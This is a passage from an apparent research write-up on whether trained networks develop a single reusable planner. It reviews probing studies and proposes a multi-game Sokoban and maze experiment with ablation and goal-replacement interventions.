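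Ma and Rui found that most of the models they tested did not use the rhyme information that probes could read at the end of the first line, which is a further reason for caution. None of these studies shows one planner serving several tasks. The models studied were also much smaller than the leading ones of late 2026, except perhaps Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose size Anthropic has not published. Planning increased with size in the Qwen-3 family, so a larger model might have a more unified planning mechanism, or just more separate ones.

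### An experiment with several games

A convincing test would train one network on several games and give it the goal as a separate input. The games could all use the same grid: ordinary Sokoban, a version where the player can also pull boxes, a version where boxes slide, and a maze with exits of different colours. Training would leave out some combinations of rules and goals. The network would learn from reward alone, so it could not copy a planner's moves.

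The network would also need enough capacity to learn a separate planner for each game. In a very small network, the games might share components only because there is no room for separate ones, so sharing would be weak evidence that training favours it. For comparison, researchers could train a separate network on each game and look for the same planning components.

They would then have to locate the planning components in one game and intervene on them in the others. The possible explanations predict different results:

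| Intervention | One reused planner | Shared world model only | Separate routines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable the planning components found in Sokoban | Long routes fail in every game | Long routes fail only in Sokoban | Long routes fail only in Sokoban |
| Alter the representation of how a push works | Routes change in every game with pushing | Responses change in every game with pushing | Responses change only in the game where it was found |
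| Replace the goal during a level | The whole route changes to suit the new goal | Responses change only for familiar goals | Responses change only for familiar goals |
| Combine familiar rules with an unfamiliar goal | The network finds a good route | The network predicts moves well but often fails to find a route | The network usually fails |

Disabling a component that detects walls would damage every game too, so the first test needs a control that checks whether the network can still recognise objects, predict the result of a single move and solve levels that need only one push. If the network lost only the ability to form longer routes, and lost it in every game, a shared planner would be the best explanation.

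Replacing the network's goal would be the most direct test of Wentworth's proposal. The researchers could record the network's representation of "reach the blue exit" in one maze and insert it while the network was heading for the red exit in another. If the proposal is right, the network should then represent a new route to the blue exit and follow it to the end. A change in the next move alone would not be enough evidence, because a stored response could also produce it.

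To test whether compression favours reuse, the researchers would repeat the training with 2, 4, 8 and 16 games, with the same amount of practice per game. If the argument is right, networks trained on few games should have separate routines, and those trained on many should share a planner. Stronger pressure towards short descriptions should make sharing begin with fewer games, while a larger penalty on thinking time should delay it. If sharing did not become more common as the number of games grew, compression would be a poor explanation for any reuse the networks showed.
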